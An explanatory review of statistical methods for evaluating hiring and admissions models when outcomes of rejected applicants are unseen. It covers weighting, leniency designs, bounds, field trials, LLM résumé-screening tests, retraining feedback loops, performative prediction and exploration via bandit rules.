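| Standard formula for selection on the score | −0.016 | 0.143 | −0.081 |
| Formula for selection on an unrecorded variable | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Plain weighting | −0.101 | −0.128 | −0.157 |
| Capped and rescaled weighting | −0.004 | −0.008 | 0.000 |

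The middle column is a concern for anyone who trains a model on hires, because the model performs better on hires than it would on applicants. The classical formulas increase this overestimate because they assume that range restriction always lowers measured validity. Weighting without rescaling performs badly throughout, so the rescaling is essential.

However, the simulation makes the hardest part easy by giving the method each candidate's true chance of being hired, with some random noise added. A real employer would have to estimate that chance from résumés and other records, which may omit what impressed the interviewer. Bakhos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can correct for selection only among applicants who had some chance of being hired, such as those with the basic qualifications.

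### Combining weights with predictions

A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, which predicts the outcome for every applicant. Let m(X) be that prediction and p(X) the propensity. For each applicant, the estimate is

m(X) + (D / p(X)) × (Y − m(X))

and the analyst averages it over the whole applicant pool. For rejected applicants D is 0, so only the prediction counts. For hires, the second term corrects the prediction by the weighted amount it missed.

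Suppose the outcome model in the referral example wrongly predicts a 50% chance of success for everyone. The 50 hires with referrals produced 15 more successes than predicted, and each of these counts twice. The 10 hires without referrals produced one fewer than predicted, which counts ten times. The correction is 30 − 10 = 20 successes among 200 applicants, which raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. If the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, its prediction errors average zero and the estimate is still 60%. Only the outcome model or the weights, not both, must therefore be right.

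Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this to the case where future applicants also differ from past ones. They estimate the model's average error, so the loss replaces Y in the formula, and they add a weight that makes the old pool resemble the new one. Besides the two conditions that weighting needs, they assume that people with the same features succeed equally often in both pools, and that no kind of applicant is vastly more common in the new pool than in the old one. No data set can confirm that success rates match in this way, or that the selector used no relevant unrecorded information. They did not test their estimator on hiring, but on intensive-care records it tracked the true error better than methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the difference between the pools.

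The term "doubly robust" can be falsely reassuring here, because the method protects against a badly fitted model but not against missing information. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar colleges, the outcome model would predict 80% for applicants from unfamiliar colleges, and the weights would make each of the 50 hires count as ten people. Both are wrong because the employer never recorded the work samples, so the combined estimate is also 80%, while the true figure is 30%.

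### Comparing strict and lenient selectors

Comparing selectors who differ in strictness can help when some of the information they used was not recorded. Suppose an employer randomly assigns 1,000 applicants' files to each of two recruiters. The strict recruiter hires 300 people, of whom 195 succeed, and the lenient one hires 500, of whom 300 succeed. Because the files were assigned randomly, the two sets differ only by chance, even in qualities that nobody recorded.

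*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction that uses this to compare a model with a human. It works as follows:

1. Take only the lenient recruiter's files.
2. Leave out the 500 people that recruiter rejected, since they have no outcomes.
3. Rank the 500 hires by the model's score.
4. Remove the lowest-scoring 200, so that 300 are left, as many as the strict recruiter hired.
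5. Count the failures and compare them with the strict recruiter's.

If 75 of the remaining 300 failed, the failure rate is 75 per 1,000 files, compared with 105 for the strict recruiter. Using the model to remove 200 people from the lenient recruiter's list therefore results in fewer failures than relying on the strict recruiter. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, so nobody has to guess how a rejected applicant would have done.

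The comparison is valid only if applicants are assigned to recruiters at random. If the lenient recruiter handles referrals, who are stronger on average, a model could get the lower failure rate without any predictive skill.

Contraction also tests the model only in combination with the lenient recruiter, because everyone in the final 300 got past both. If that recruiter used unrecorded information, the result can overstate how well the model would do alone. In the colleges example, contracting the 250 hires to the 50 the model ranks highest leaves the 50 from unfamiliar colleges, 80% of whom succeeded. If the model chose alone, without anyone looking at work samples, it would pick people from the same colleges, and 30% of them would succeed.

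Contraction also cannot test a model that accepts a larger share of people than the most lenient selector did. This limit is mild in bail, where judges may release most defendants, but in a college where even the most generous reader recommends only 15% of applicants, the method cannot test how well a model would choose among the other 85%.

Economists also use these differences in leniency as an instrument, something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. In the example, the lenient recruiter made 200 more hires than the strict one and got 105 more successes. Dividing 105 by 200 gives a success rate of 52.5% for the borderline applicants whom only the lenient recruiter would hire. An employer deciding whether to hire more people would want to know this rate.

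The division is valid only if the lenient recruiter would also have hired everyone the strict one did. If the strict recruiter hired some people the lenient one would have rejected, the 200 extra hires are the number of people gained minus the number lost, and 52.5% doesn't describe any actual group. The recruiter must also affect performance only through the hiring decision, which isn't the case if he trains the people he hires.

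*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on these methods, warns that measuring a selector's leniency from all of that selector's decisions can bias the estimate, because the measure applied to each applicant then includes the decision on that applicant. This hardly matters with a few selectors who each decide thousands of cases, but it does with many selectors. The manual recommends an estimator that leaves out each case when calculating the leniency that applies to it. The estimator can also handle many control variables, which helps if files are assigned to selectors at random only within each vacancy.

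Random assignment doesn't fit well with how colleges and employers usually divide the work. Admissions officers often cover a region to get to know its high schools, and recruiters tend to handle particular vacancies, so different selectors see different kinds of applicants. It is unknown how many organisations assign files at random, but it does happen. For example, *Hiring as Exploration*, a study described in a later section, used differences between screeners at one large firm. An organisation that already distributes applications by software could randomise the first reader within each region or vacancy with almost no extra work.

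### Bounds

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates for a group without assuming anything about its rejected applicants. In the colleges example, the employer hired 200 of 500 familiar applicants, and 120 of those hired succeeded. If all 300 rejected applicants would have failed, the group's success rate is 120 out of 500, or 24%. If all would have succeeded, it is 420 out of 500, or 84%. For the unfamiliar group, the limits are 40 and 490 out of 500, or 8% and 98%. The gap between the limits always equals the share of applicants rejected, so more data from an equally selective employer will not narrow it.

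Assumptions will, and the analyst can add them one at a time:

| Assumption | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24–84% | 8–98% |
| Rejected applicants would do no better than hires with the same file | 24–60% | 8–80% |
| They would also do at least half as well | 42–60% | 44–80% |
| True rate | 60% | 30% |

It seems reasonable to assume that the employer's choices were no worse than random, and this lowers the upper limits. The last assumption rules out the true value, even though it sounds modest. Because the work samples were so informative, rejected applicants from unfamiliar colleges would have succeeded only 24% of the time, less than a third as often as the hires. If an analyst reports only 44–80%, the mistake is hard to notice because the range looks cautious.

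Randomly assigning files to recruiters narrows the possible range of the overall success rate without any assumption about the rejected applicants. The range is 19.5% to 89.5% based on the strict recruiter's 1,000 files, and 30% to 80% based on the lenient recruiter's. Both sets come from the same pool, so the narrower range applies to both. If one recruiter is more open to applicants from unfamiliar colleges and the other to those from familiar ones, the analyst can use the narrower range for each group.

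Wide bounds can still be useful. The model in the example would replace the employer's 250 hires, 64% of whom succeeded, with 250 people from unfamiliar colleges. Without assumptions, the employer can say only that between 8% and 98% of the replacements would succeed. Because that range includes 64%, the employer should conclude that its records can't show whether the model is an improvement. The test on held-out hires gave a confident but wrong answer. Liu and colleagues derive limits on trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when a selector may have seen unrecorded information, though only for a specific choice of error measures.

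### Randomised trials

An employer can also divide new applicants at random, screen half with the model and half as before, and follow both groups. This test requires no assumptions about the old records.

A trial can even compare how many mistaken rejections two methods make without observing any rejected applicant's outcome. Suppose applicants are split at random into two halves, each with 1,000 applicants and 100 jobs, and 60 hires succeed under the old method and 70 under the model. Each half contains about the same number of people who would succeed, N. The old method rejected N − 60 of them and the model rejected N − 70, so the model made about ten fewer mistaken rejections, whatever N is. Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed formal methods for evaluating decisions under selective labels and applied them in criminal justice. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems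 when humans make the decisions*, credits their work with clarifying and improving on the rules of thumb evaluators now use.

Ten extra successes could easily be luck in a trial of this size, since the standard error of the difference is about 11. The employer would need roughly 9,500 applicants in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. This is one reason the best trials come from companies that recruit on a very large scale.

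Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018) reports an early field experiment at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. Candidates picked by a machine-learning model were 14% more likely than those picked by human screeners to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. They were also more productive once hired.

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to ordinary résumé screening or to a route that began with a video interview conducted by AI. The final interviewers, who did not know which route a candidate had taken, passed 53% of the finalists from the AI route and 29% of those from résumé screening. But this outcome is another human judgement, and a high pass rate among finalists doesn't show how many good applicants a route turned away earlier.

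In the largest trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more job starts, and 17% more people were still employed after 30 days. These figures count every applicant in each group, so they avoid the distortion that comes from comparing only those who were hired. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the trial shows that AI can conduct a useful interview, not that a model can choose whom to hire. Thirty days is also a short time to judge an employee.

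Limited places can distort a trial too. If both halves compete for the same jobs and the model works faster, its candidates may take places that the other half would have filled. The model then looks better than it would if it screened everyone. An employer can avoid this by randomising whole vacancies instead of individual applicants, but this requires many vacancies.

### Testing language models on résumés with a known order

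Employers who use a general language model to compare résumés may have no outcomes at all. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this by testing screeners on résumés whose correct order is already known. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write, for each one, a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A screener should choose the résumé with more of what the job description asks for, and decline to choose when two résumés show equal qualifications.

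The table shows how often four of the nine models chose the better résumé. Where there are two figures, the results differed between résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% and 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% and 90% | 98% and 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% and 59% | 86% and 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% and 50% | 76% and 88% |

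These numbers make the better models look worse than they were. About 90% of GPT-5's errors were refusals to choose, so it picked the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of all pairs. An employer can send the undecided pairs to a person, though many real systems don't let the model abstain. The models were less reliable when two candidates were equally qualified and the right answer was to abstain. When the résumés contained signs of race or gender, most models picked one of the two more than 10% of the time. Accuracy also fell by nine points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from a Reddit forum.

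Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 résumés in the same way for 14 jobs in India and tested four recent open-weight models. All four chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can detect this order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

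The results also depended on the kind of answer requested. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When they asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model accepted every version. A score therefore shows differences that a yes-or-no answer misses, but the same score means different things from different models, since the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

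These tests can show that a screener is unfit for use if it prefers a candidate with strictly fewer qualifications, but passing them proves much less. In every unequal pair, one résumé has all the qualifications on the other plus more. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and the recruiter has to decide which matter most. The tests also assume that the job description defines merit. Employers often ask for years of experience, which has a correlation of just 0.07 with performance in the revised figures. A model that always preferred the more experienced candidate could score perfectly on pairs that differ only in experience, yet be almost useless for finding people who do the job well.

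## What happens when a model's decisions become its next training data?

An employer that keeps using a screening model collects new records every year and can retrain the model on them. But the model helped choose the people in those records. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions help determine its next training data.

Retraining normally corrects a model's mistakes over time, but in selection it mostly corrects wrong acceptances. If an employer hires someone the model wrongly recommended, it sees the poor performance, and the next training set includes it. The employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, so no outcome can contradict the model's prediction.

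### Ten unlucky hires

Suppose an employer hires from a group only while its estimate of the group's success rate is at least 40%. The true rate is 50%, so the employer ought to keep hiring. It hires ten people and checks the results. Successes are as likely as heads in ten coin tosses, so the chance of three or fewer is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 17%

The numbers in brackets show how many of the 1,024 possible sequences have zero, one, two and three successes. In these cases the estimate is 30% or lower, so the employer stops hiring from the group. It then gets no further outcomes, so the estimate never changes.

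If many employers did this and each checked only once, the lucky ones would go on hiring and their estimates would approach 50%. The unlucky ones would stop hiring, and their estimates would stay at 26% on average. The average across all employers would settle at about 46%, although nobody started with a prejudice or a biased sample. An employer that checks again after every hire has more chances to be unlucky, and the probability that it eventually stops hiring is about 45%.

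If a group's true success rate is 30%, the employer would want to avoid hiring from it. There is a 35% chance that at least four of the first ten hires succeed, which leads the employer to overrate the group and keep hiring from it. But each new hire adds an outcome, and by the hundredth there is only about a 2% chance that the observed success rate is 40% or more. The employer therefore corrects an overrating after some bad hires, whereas it can underrate a group indefinitely.

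*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) builds an economic model around this asymmetry and finds support for its main predictions in an experimental labour market. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) analyses firms that always hire whoever looks best at the moment. In the model, firms rarely hire minority workers and so go on underestimating them, often even when the minority is only slightly smaller than the majority.

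There is also evidence from real hiring, though people made the decisions. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, studied more than 27,000 managers, each hiring for one department, at a large US retailer from 2009 to 2016. Replacing staff is expensive, so they treated a hire who left quickly as a bad experience. They estimate that managers' first experiences alone reduced later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company. Good and bad experiences were about as common with Black hires as with white ones, but managers reacted more strongly to bad experiences with Black hires.

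Another possible explanation is that some managers were prejudiced from the start and drove their Black hires away. If so, we would expect them to have taken longer to hire their first Black worker and to have kept having bad experiences with Black hires. Benson and Lepage found neither pattern. Managers with a bad early experience were less likely to have one with later Black hires, which suggests that they had raised their standard for Black applicants. A higher standard for one group produces bias reversal in a model trained on outcomes.

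Managers responded only to their own hires, not to those of colleagues in the same store. A model trained on the whole company's records would have far more data than any one manager, and Benson and Lepage suggest that such algorithms could help. Pooling makes ten unlucky hires matter much less. It helps less with applicants who are rare across the company, such as graduates of one small college, and any mistake the model makes affects every store.

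### Groups that never enter the data

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) showed that regular retraining can leave a group permanently excluded. In their terms, a system censors a group if it rejects every member in every round, so none of the members' outcomes enter the training data. They name hiring as one place this could happen, but describe their simulations in terms of lending.

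In these simulations, 15% of applicants belong to a group whose successful members are all missing from the first training set. In each of 12 rounds, the model accepts anyone with a predicted chance of success above 50%, then retrains on the growing set of recorded outcomes. The table compares this system with one that started from representative data, in the simplest version of the simulation. AUC measures how reliably the model ranks successes above failures.

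| First training set | Share of the group accepted | AUC on recorded outcomes | AUC on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's successes missing | 0% | 79.5% | 67.1% |
| Representative | 58.6% | 77.9% | 77.7% |

Although the model that excluded the group was much worse in reality, it looked slightly better on the recorded outcomes, so a developer who monitored accuracy every year would have seen no reason to change it.

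Label errors can also start the process. Chien and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants, of whom 70 would succeed. If the first records wrongly list 40% of those successes as failures, the data contain only 42 successes. The model then estimates a 42% success rate and rejects all similar applicants. Recording later outcomes correctly would not fix the estimate, because the rejected applicants have no later outcomes to record.

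A temporary change in policy can have the same effect. In another simulation, a single adjustment to the model in the first round excluded the group from then on. An employer that raised its cut-off during a hiring freeze could therefore go on rejecting some kinds of applicants after the freeze ended.

Some of the people a model never accepts would have done badly, so excluding them isn't a mistake. But the employer can't tell from its records whether a rejected applicant would have done badly or well. Later researchers have looked for ways to train models despite these missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a second model to predict them and accounts for the uncertainty in those predictions. In partly simulated settings, this did about as well as a method that had access to every outcome.

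### When applicants respond to the model

A model can also change who applies or how they apply. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the population it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the theory, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In one of its examples, a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers take that road and the prediction turns out wrong.

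Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population's features and outcomes once the college or employer uses the model θ. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Retraining then works as follows. In round t the college uses θₜ and collects data from D(θₜ). It picks the next model to minimise the average loss on those data:

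θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average loss on D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the smallest loss on the population it produces.

Suppose a college publishes the average test score it expects from next year's applicants, and applicants prepare harder when the figure is higher. If the college publishes θ, the actual average is 40 + 0.5θ. Each year the college replaces its forecast with the latest average. Starting from 60, the forecasts are 70, 75, 77.5 and so on, approaching 80. The stable point is 80 because a forecast of 80 produces an average of 80.

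Retraining always reaches a single stable point if

ε × β / γ < 1

ε is the most the population can shift when θ changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which is what training responds to. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between θ and the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the test score example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every year. If applicants' average rose by 1.5 points for every point in the forecast, the distance would grow by half each year, so a forecast two points too high would be three points too high the next year.

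Convergence doesn't mean that the model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never give a reason to change the model, even if a different model would have a smaller loss on the population that it would itself produce. They also point out that a model's user can reduce its errors by steering, which means changing the population to suit the model. A college that discouraged everyone with an unusual background from applying might predict grades more accurately, but few people would call that an improvement.

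The basic theory makes two assumptions that fit admissions badly. It assumes that the same model always produces the same population, but applicants may spend years preparing for rules they heard about from older students. It also assumes that the college sees an outcome for everyone in D(θ).

### Retraining on accepted applicants only

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo drop the assumption that every outcome is visible. Their main example is the case mentioned earlier, in which training pushes a model's only adjustable number, θ, to its limit. In hiring terms, 90% of applicants come from unfamiliar colleges (x = −1), 10% come from familiar ones (x = 1), and every applicant would succeed. The model predicts that an applicant will succeed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. The employer hires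 everyone for whom θx is at least 0.

If the employer could see every outcome, the best θ would be 0. That model gives everyone a 50% chance of success and accepts them all. But if θ starts above 0, the employer hires only people from familiar colleges. All of them succeed, so retraining raises θ to its upper limit, B. With B at 5, the final model gives applicants from familiar colleges a 99.3% chance of success and those from unfamiliar ones 0.7%, when the true figure for both is 100%.

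The model ends up as far from the right answer as the range of θ allows. Nobody in this example changes their behaviour because of the model, so the missing outcomes cause all of the error. The example is contrived, since the model is too simple to predict 100% for both groups even with complete data. It proves that retraining on accepted applicants has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for a real employer.

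The proposed remedy is to include rejected applicants in training and assume, within limits, the success rates that would make the model's predictions least accurate. Suppose accepted applicants with a test score of 80 succeed 60% of the time, and the developer assumes that the chance of success changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. Rejected applicants with a score of 70 would then succeed between 50% and 70% of the time. The method gives each prediction for these applicants at least the loss it would have at the end of that range where the loss is larger. A prediction of 1% would therefore receive a high loss, even though the employer has no outcome data for people with that score.

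Valdrighi and colleagues prove that repeated training with this method eventually stays within a distance of

κ / (1 − εβ/γ)

from the stable point that complete data would give. Here κ is the largest gap that the missing outcomes can cause in one round. If εβ/γ is 0.5, for instance, the final error is at most twice κ. A higher acceptance rate or narrower limits make κ smaller.

An experiment tested the worst-case method on simulated lending, not hiring, using real credit score data and 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. The lender's predictions raised the later credit scores of people who were likely to repay and lowered those of people who were not. The worst-case method came closer than any other method tested to the stable point that complete data would give. Training on accepted borrowers from earlier rounds as well as the latest one was barely better than using the latest round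 alone. A doubly robust estimator became extremely inaccurate, probably because a fixed cut-off gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance, which violates the estimator's overlap assumption.

The method requires a limit on how quickly the chance of success can change as applicants' characteristics change. In the main tests, the researchers supplied the true limit, though the loss hardly changed when they set it 50% too high or too low. A real employer with a fixed cut-off can't learn this limit from the people it accepts. In another test, the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so the remedy may itself require some of this random acceptance, or exploration, which the next section covers.

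### Investing, gaming and staying away

Applicants who learn what raises their score may acquire the skill the model is meant to detect. Chien and colleagues simulated a policy of telling each rejected applicant which changes would get them accepted, and assumed that everyone made the changes and reapplied. When the changes raised applicants' real chances of success, acceptance from the excluded group rose from 0% to about 42%. The model also regained roughly half of the accuracy it had lost because of the exclusion, measured by AUC on all applicants. When the changes affected only the model's inputs, it regained about a tenth.

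Expecting rejection can discourage people from gaining qualifications. Oxera's *Discrimination in labour markets* describes the Coate–Loury economic model, in which employers believe that one group is less qualified and hire fewer of its members for good jobs. Members of the group then have less reason to invest in qualifications, so the belief comes true. This resembles a stable point, where a screening model could keep making perfectly accurate predictions. Testing its accuracy would not reveal that the employer's decisions had helped create the difference between the groups.

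Some people may stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies several kinds of feedback loop, including one in which a model's decisions affect who enters the applicant pool, and warns that a whole group could disappear from it. This is harder to detect than rejection because people who never apply leave no file. It can also make a selector look more welcoming. If an employer accepts 20 of 100 applicants from a group and the 60 with the weakest files then stop applying, the group's selection rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though the employer still accepts only 20 people from it.

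Gaming means changing the features without changing the outcome they are supposed to predict, for example by adding a résumé keyword for a skill one doesn't have. Writing with AI is a less clear case, because it can also help an employer see real ability that poor prose would hide. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, cites an experiment in which an older kind of writing software increased hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied.

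### Applications written with AI

The best evidence on how language models have changed applications comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs and write a short proposal for each. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the job. Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired by the same amount as lowering the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

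After language models became common, employers valued tailored proposals much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, those that workers spent less effort on were more tailored.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The 19% is a simulated result, although some later papers cite it as an observed effect. In the actual market, Galdin and Silbert observed that tailoring stopped predicting success.

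Other studies have found mixed results on whether AI helps the people who use it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used Freelancer.com data and found that access to the AI tool made cover letters more tailored and increased callbacks. Weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found larger improvements for weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. The settings may explain the difference. Even if a new tool increases callbacks for the people who have it, that doesn't mean everyone would benefit if all applicants had it, since they compete for the same jobs.

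A screening model trained on old applications would give tailored letters too much credit. Retraining can fix only part of this error, because the new data will include people who were selected because of a polished letter and then did badly, but not strong applicants whom the old model rejected for their plain letters.

Employers can turn to evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari reports that employers studied by Cui and colleagues shifted their attention towards work histories. In his own theoretical model, AI writing tools can be profitable for the companies that sell them and still lower total welfare, even if employers can identify the best applicants. When weaker applicants can imitate a good application with little effort, stronger ones have to produce something more impressive to stand out, which can take more effort than AI saves them.

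### Screeners that favour AI-written text

Language models now both write and screen applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, had several language models write new versions, and then had the same models screen both. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Instructing the screener to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17 to 63%.

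*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written letters with each other. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when judged on CVs alone.

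Small advantages can still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination, all 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small model that runs on a laptop, and all 25 weaker ones used one of the most favoured models. About two of the stronger candidates then lost their place in the top half because of the difference in models. About two more would have lost theirs when the letters were added, even if everyone had used the same model. Real applicants wouldn't divide so neatly, so the usual effect is probably smaller. But Pagan and colleagues didn't include letters written without AI, which might do worse.

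Most of the preference came from measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter resembled the job advertisement. Applicants can easily learn to exploit this. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the style that popular models favour comes to dominate applicant pools after repeated rounds of hiring. If everyone adopted that style, nobody would gain an advantage from it, and employers would learn even less from the letters. Lock-in is still a prediction, because neither study followed real applicants over several rounds.

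### What has been seen in deployed systems

Nobody appears to have measured a feedback loop in a deployed admissions or hiring model over several rounds of retraining. The retailer and Freelancer.com studies used real hiring records, but human managers and clients made the decisions. The evidence that a model can shut out a group through retraining comes from proofs and simulations. The claims that rejected groups invest less or stop applying to places that use such models come from theory, and the evidence that screeners favour AI-written text comes from controlled experiments.

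At least one live system has the conditions for a loop. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a model at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, the model has recommended candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Jobindex trained it on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, and doesn't know who eventually got hired. From April 2023 to July 2025, recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times for the vacancies studied. About 15% of the candidates contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively, and the rest never answered.

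If Jobindex retrains the model on these replies, its recommendations will influence its own training data. But recruiters can also ignore the recommendations and search the database themselves, so some replies come from people the model would not have recommended, which probably weakens any feedback loop. Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of the lists that recruiters and the model produced, but did not test whether the model's behaviour changed with retraining.

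The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that these loops are rare, because the usual accuracy checks can miss them, as the censoring simulations showed. An employer could easily look for a loop by checking how long ago it last hired each kind of applicant. A long gap would mean that the model has no recent evidence about those applicants, although only their outcomes could show whether rejecting them is right.

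## Should some applicants be accepted in order to learn about them?

If a model wrongly rejects everyone in a group, the employer can find the mistake only by accepting some of them anyway, which is called exploration. The drawback is that some of those people will probably do worse than the applicants whose places they take.

### Slot machines and applicants

Statisticians call this trade-off the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payout rates. The gambler can play the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) or try one with a short record (exploration), which may cost money now but can reveal a better machine. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each play. For an employer, that information is the applicant's file, and the payoff is how well the person does if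 hired.

A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which scores each applicant as

score = prediction + k × uncertainty

Suppose k is 1. An applicant with a predicted chance of success of 0.30 ± 0.02 scores 0.32, and one with 0.25 ± 0.10 scores 0.35, so the rule selects the second. With k set to 0, as in ordinary supervised learning, it would select the first. The second applicant is probably weaker but could be much stronger, and the employer would learn more from hiring that applicant.

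The bonus shrinks as outcomes arrive. An uncertainty of 0.10 corresponds to about 19 past outcomes. If there were outcomes for 100 similar people, with the same 25% success rate, the uncertainty would be about 0.04, and the second applicant would lose with a score of 0.29.

The rule also makes an employer less likely to give up on a group because of an unlucky start. In the earlier example, an employer that hired ten people and needed an estimated success rate of at least 40% to continue had a 17% chance of wrongly giving up on a group. With k = 1, three successes in ten give a score of 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44, so the employer continues. It gives up only after two or fewer successes, which happens about 5% of the time.

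### One firm's 88,666 applications

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the rule on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. They released the study as a working paper in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026.

The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their files alone, and only one in ten interviews led to a hire. Interviews take up the time of highly paid staff, so the company had good reason to choose interviewees better. Li and colleagues therefore trained their models to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it.

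The supervised model and the exploring model started from the same logistic regression, trained on the people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each then worked through the 39,947 later applications in rounds of 100, choosing as many people as the recruiters had and retraining on the results. The supervised model chose the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, with k set to 1.96, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

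The bonus depends on how unusual an applicant's features are. With one feature, the bonus is the applicant's distance from the average, divided by the square root of the sum of past interviewees' squared distances. Suppose 10 of 100 past interviewees studied theatre, coded as 1 for theatre and 0 for anything else. The average is 0.1 and the squared distances add up to 9, so a theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.9 / 3 = 0.30 and anyone else gets 0.1 / 3 = 0.03. With 1,000 interviewees in the same proportions, the bonuses fall to 0.09 and 0.01.

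| | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018–19 | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model's choices | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model's choices | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models seem to have chosen much better than the recruiters, but the supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Nobody programmed the exploring model to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because they were rarer in the data and partly because other features of their files were also rarer.

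The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the models chose many applicants whom the recruiters had turned down. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways.

The researchers ranked only the people the company had interviewed, using the exploring model, the supervised model, and a third model that imitated the recruiters, then compared the top halves. The company hired 17% of those whom only the exploring model put in the top half, and 6% of those whom only the imitation model put there. The supervised model did about as well as the exploring one. This comparison doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, but it doesn't count the recruiters' success in screening out weak applicants before the interview.

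Weighting interviewees to represent similar applicants produced the 32% and 27% in the table. This method assumes that the recruiters used no relevant information that wasn't recorded. That is more plausible here than in most hiring, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the software usually hid cover letters and résumé formatting. But the recruiters could see which college someone had attended, while the models had only its rank.

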